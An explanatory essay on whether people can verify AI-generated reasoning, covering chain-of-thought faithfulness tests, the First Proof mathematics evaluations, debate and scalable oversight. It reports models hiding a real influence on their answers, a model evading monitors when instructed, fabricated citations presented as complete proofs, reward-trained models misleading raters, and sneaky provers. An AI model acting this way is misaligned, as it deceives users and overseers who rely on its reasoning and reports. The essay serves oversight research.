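An explanation can help scientists see where a model will fail before they have any results to compare. Physicists know why land should warm faster than the sea, so they can tell that an emulator which cools the land in a warmer world is wrong. Even a rough understanding of how a program works can be enough. Biologists can't explain AlphaFold's individual predictions, but they know that it relies on positions that change together in related proteins, so they have reason to be careful with antibodies, which share no evolutionary history with their targets.

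The history of aspirin shows the value and limits of an explanation. Vane found that the drug blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Some of them also protect the stomach, which explains why aspirin can irritate it. Researchers later used this knowledge to design painkillers that were easier on the stomach, including rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. But Vioxx also raised the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial confirmed this.

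## Can people check a language model's reasoning on questions they could not answer?

A physicist who knows why land warms faster than the sea can reject an emulator that gets this wrong. Language models give an explanation with almost every answer, even when no proof checker or quick experiment can settle the question. Someone who could not have answered the question might still check the model's argument for flaws. This will fail if the text leaves out what really led to the answer, or if the reader can't tell a bad argument from a good one.

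### Planting a hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. The model writes a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything written so far, so it can use its earlier steps like notes on scratch paper. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

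A chain of thought is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Nobody can simply read this off the model's weights, so researchers plant a cause of their own and check whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the steps:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say C.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, say B. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
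3. If the model now answers B, the researcher counts the answer as influenced by the hint.
4. A second language model reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness score is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 100 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 25 of them, the score is 25 per cent. In the other 75, the model may give chemical reasons for B just after giving chemical reasons for C.

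Young's design follows an experiment that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They used six kinds of hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were usually longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on questions where a planted clue marked a wrong answer as the one that would earn a reward. The model learned to follow the clue almost every time, but in most versions of the test it mentioned the clue less than 2 per cent of the time.

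Young gave similar hints to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The table compares some of the results with Anthropic's.

| Model | Who tested it | Influenced answers that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | Young | 85% |
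| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | Young | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | Young | 40% |

R1's score nearly doubled between the two studies. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his grader used a looser definition of acknowledgement and that DeepSeek may have updated the model. Grading the same answers by a second method raised the average from 70 to 83 per cent and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. Adding any text to a question can also change a model's answer, so some of the answers he counts as influenced may have changed for other reasons. The scores are good evidence that models often leave out a real influence, but they don't reliably measure how often a particular model does so.

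How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 54 per cent, and being told that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation 36 per cent. The last two resemble ordinary use, in which people often mention what they or an expert already think. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning without any planted hint. For example, a model asked separately whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter may say yes both times and give plausible reasons for each answer.

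People who read only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found words connected with the hint in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought, but in only 29 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary that leaves most things out.

### Why the text can still be useful

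The hint experiment may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, points out that a model might write down its reasoning either because it tends to or because it cannot solve the problem otherwise.

The second reason comes from the *transformer*, the design most language models use. A transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model has already written. A short calculation can fit within the layers, but a long one, in which each step needs the result of the one before, has to go through the chain of thought.

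Choosing B because a professor prefers it takes almost no calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The hint experiment therefore tests how often a model mentions an influence, not whether it can do difficult reasoning without writing it down. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR made the hints harder to use, so that models had to work out what they meant, and the models nearly always did so in their chains of thought.

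Korbak and colleagues don't claim that people can read everything of interest. A chain of thought may contain only part of the reasoning, and a model could in principle give words private meanings, though models tend to use words much as people do because they learned from human writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the text, from *coverage*, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A page of clear algebra that skips the decisive step has high legibility but low coverage.

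Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because several ordinary engineering decisions could end it. If developers reward only right answers, the text may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning for looking good, the model may learn to write reasoning that has less to do with how it reaches its answers. A new design might also let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

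OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, but concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

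Astra also uses a *looped* transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing anything, so more of the reasoning can stay unwritten. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Readers who can check an argument themselves have less need for it to be faithful. If every step of a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model found the steps in that order or guessed the answer first. Faithfulness matters when the argument depends on something the reader can't see. Suppose a model recommends one of two treatments and cites five trials in its favour. A doctor can look up all five, but can't tell from them whether the model weighed the evidence or picked the treatment its user seemed to prefer and then looked for support.

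### First Proof

Experts usually agree on whether a proof works, so mathematics is a good place to test whether they can judge arguments a model writes in ordinary language. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and encrypted the answers. The answers had never been on the internet, so a model could not have copied them. *First Proof* (2026), the paper introducing the experiment, describes the aim as finding out what AI systems can prove "without an expert in the loop".

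The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tried the ten questions on public models, they got confident-sounding proofs for all of them, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought as many as six of its own ten attempts were probably right. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had to reassess one attempt that had first seemed likely to be correct after experts criticised it. The organisers had planned no formal grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some of the submitted proofs almost impossible to vet. They also couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had helped.

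For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new questions without human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to two or three referees. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or had only faults that the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair unsupervised.

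Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, programs that call a language model many times, have it check its work and combine the results.

| System | Passed | Needed major repairs | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (harness) | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

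ProofCouncil produced nothing for one question because of a technical fault. Of the 39 proofs the systems produced, 17 passed. One of ProofCouncil's proofs, about an equation with random noise, used a new approach that impressed the referees. It also established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

The faults in the others were often where a reader most needed help. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems tended to prove routine points in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest step, perhaps with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". On a question by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The invented theorem was essentially equivalent to what the model was supposed to prove.

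Anyone with the paper could catch that mistake, but some of the others needed a specialist. On the question about random noise, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere. It holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions too sparse to affect an average, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The referees thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error. In another proof, a system presented a claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a lot of time on it, they agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

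Some unsuccessful answers were easier to deal with because they flagged a gap. On the question about random noise, answers from two of the harnesses labelled the main point as unproved, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its answer as a complete proof.

The quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether a proof was correct. Referees called one rejected proof generally lucid, although it lacked the crucial step, and called a correct one "not well written". This supports Tao's complaint that AI has broken the link between terrible writing and terrible mathematics. He was talking about bad mathematics that is written well, but a reader who judged these proofs by their style would also have rejected correct ones.

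### Scoring wrong answers below no answer

The third batch, in October, used a scale from −1 to 1 for each proof and gave 0 for no answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the system has a probability *p* of being right, it can expect to score

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is above 0 only if *p* is more than a half, so a system that can judge its own accuracy should leave out answers it rates as more likely wrong than right. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left out five of the ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that three of the five answers Siege submitted were correct. The omissions were a useful warning, but someone who trusted every submitted answer would still have been wrong twice.

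The best systems had improved a good deal. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven questions correctly for $36, and that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, answered nine for $1,888. Every question had a correct answer from at least one system. But only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, and about a third of ProofCouncil's had a negative average score for clarity. A system using Kimi K3, a model with public weights, made major errors in every answer.

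First Proof shows that specialists can judge such arguments when they have enough time. But the organisers chose questions that already had human solutions, of at most 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third, and the referees could compare a model's approach with the human one. The results therefore don't show that specialists could judge arguments on questions nobody can answer.

Refereeing is also slow. Thirty people met for two days to judge 39 proofs, which is about a day and a half of work per proof. At that rate, refereeing the roughly 560 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October without Lean proofs would take about 860 person-days. The total could be much higher, because those manuscripts were not limited to a few pages.

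### Learning to persuade

Models may also get better at writing wrong answers that people accept. Developers often train a model to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, this training rewards the mistakes they miss.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect by training models in this way to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people were more likely to approve the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. People accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers about the passages, up from 41 per cent, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple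 tests but were hard to read.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and a reader accepts 80 per cent of those. If she also accepts 41 per cent of the wrong answers, about 66 per cent of the answers she accepts are right. If she accepts 65 per cent of the wrong ones, that share falls to 55 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent she would get by accepting everything.

These were small models by today's standards, and the judges were in a hurry. But in 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar when they had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive generally also made their factual claims less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which is hard to check during a conversation.

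### Research judged by people who had done it

Most research questions have no single right answer to check a model's work against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers to an *agent*, a language model that can run programs and search the web by itself. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

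Both rejected the agent's paper, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the lack of a result as a finding. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. But the usual alternative, anonymous peer review, is not very reliable either. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been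 rejected if reviewed again. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

The authors could be confident because they had spent months on the same questions, which few people who ask a model for help have done. The experiment offered such people some hope, since AI reviewers had already raised many of the authors' objections. The reviewers never recommended accepting the agent's papers in dozens of rounds of review, but the agent responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach.

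### Debate

A reader who can't find the flaw in an argument might get another model to point it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either model decides which answer is right.

Suppose the judge has to say why a ship's captain turned back, in a long story that only the models have read. One model argues that the captain was short of fuel and quotes a log entry about the low tanks. The other argues that he wanted to save a stowaway and quotes a later scene in which he tells the mate he made up the entry. The first model replies that the captain was drunk and boasting in that scene. The second then quotes the engineer, who found the tanks nearly full on arrival. The judge has read only a few short passages, but she has good reason to choose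 the stowaway explanation. If she had heard only from the first model, she would have seen a genuine quotation and believed the wrong answer.

Debate can in theory settle questions that are far too big for the judge to work through alone. Suppose a model gives a total for 1,048,576 payments and its opponent disputes it. The judge asks the model for a subtotal for each half and checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. The opponent chooses one, and the model has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single payment is left, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and the judge compares it with its receipt. She has had to do only 20 additions. If the model's total is right, it can give true subtotals in every round, and the last payment will match its receipt.

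This works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest model breaks a false claim into so many tangled parts that nobody can say where the mistake is. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest model can then win without much more computing than a dishonest one. The proof applies only when the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, which may not be true of many real arguments.

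### How well debate works

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges couldn't see. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer out of two 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges got 76 per cent right, compared with 48 per cent without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, there was no opposing model to point out the errors of models that had learned to win people's approval.

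But Khan's judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, so a quotation could settle what happened. Pointing to the right line of a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow it. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on mathematics, programming and science as well, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When they had the same information as the debaters, however, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

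Results with people have been mixed too. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Judges who heard a debate were more accurate than those with a single AI adviser, by up to about 10 per cent, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. In another study that year, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was usually but not always right, then gave them various kinds of help. None of the methods had an overall advantage, though showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who looked things up online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they searched for evidence to support it.

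### Training models to be checkable

Developers could also train models to write arguments that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a *prover-verifier game*, using school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the process repeats.

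After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions were easier for people to check, even though no person had taken part in the training. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for being right, its solutions became harder for people to judge. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that model's. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, so the same method could train a model to deceive. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are right.

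### Breaking an argument into parts

A simpler approach is to split an argument into steps that people or other models can check one at a time. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to pick the best of many solutions to competition maths problems. A model trained on people's ratings of each step picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained only on whether the final answers were correct.

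But small doubts about the steps add up. If an argument has 40 steps and the checker is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, assuming errors in different steps are unrelated. To be 96 per cent sure of the whole argument, the checker would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of each step.

Checking the parts of an argument also can't reveal what it leaves out, such as a medical trial in which the recommended treatment failed. A second model arguing the other side might mention that trial.

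The First Proof results suggest that machine checking can help. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, used several models and repeated checks to get nine answers right, compared with Astra's seven, at more than 50 times the cost. But a harness doesn't guarantee an improvement, since MerLean, also built on Astra, got only four right.

### When the judge falls further behind

These methods have to keep working as models improve while people stay much the same. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT estimated how quickly they might fail. They had stronger and weaker language models play four games in which the weaker one tries to keep the stronger one in check, and measured the difference in ability in *Elo* points, the scale used to rate chess players. A player who is *d* points stronger has an expected score of

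1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a difference of 400 points, that is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Engels and colleagues also considered *nested* oversight, in which people supervise a model slightly stronger than themselves, which supervises a slightly stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but each extra step adds another chance to fail. They calculated the best number of steps for each game. At a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game. The estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games: one about finding a hidden traitor, one about spotting malicious code, and a war game.

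The games are simple and use models that are now old, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real system. But they suggest that the kind of task matters as much as the gap in ability. The estimated chance of success was highest in debate, perhaps because the judge only has to compare two arguments, whereas someone looking for malicious code has to find it. In every game, that chance fell further as the gap widened.
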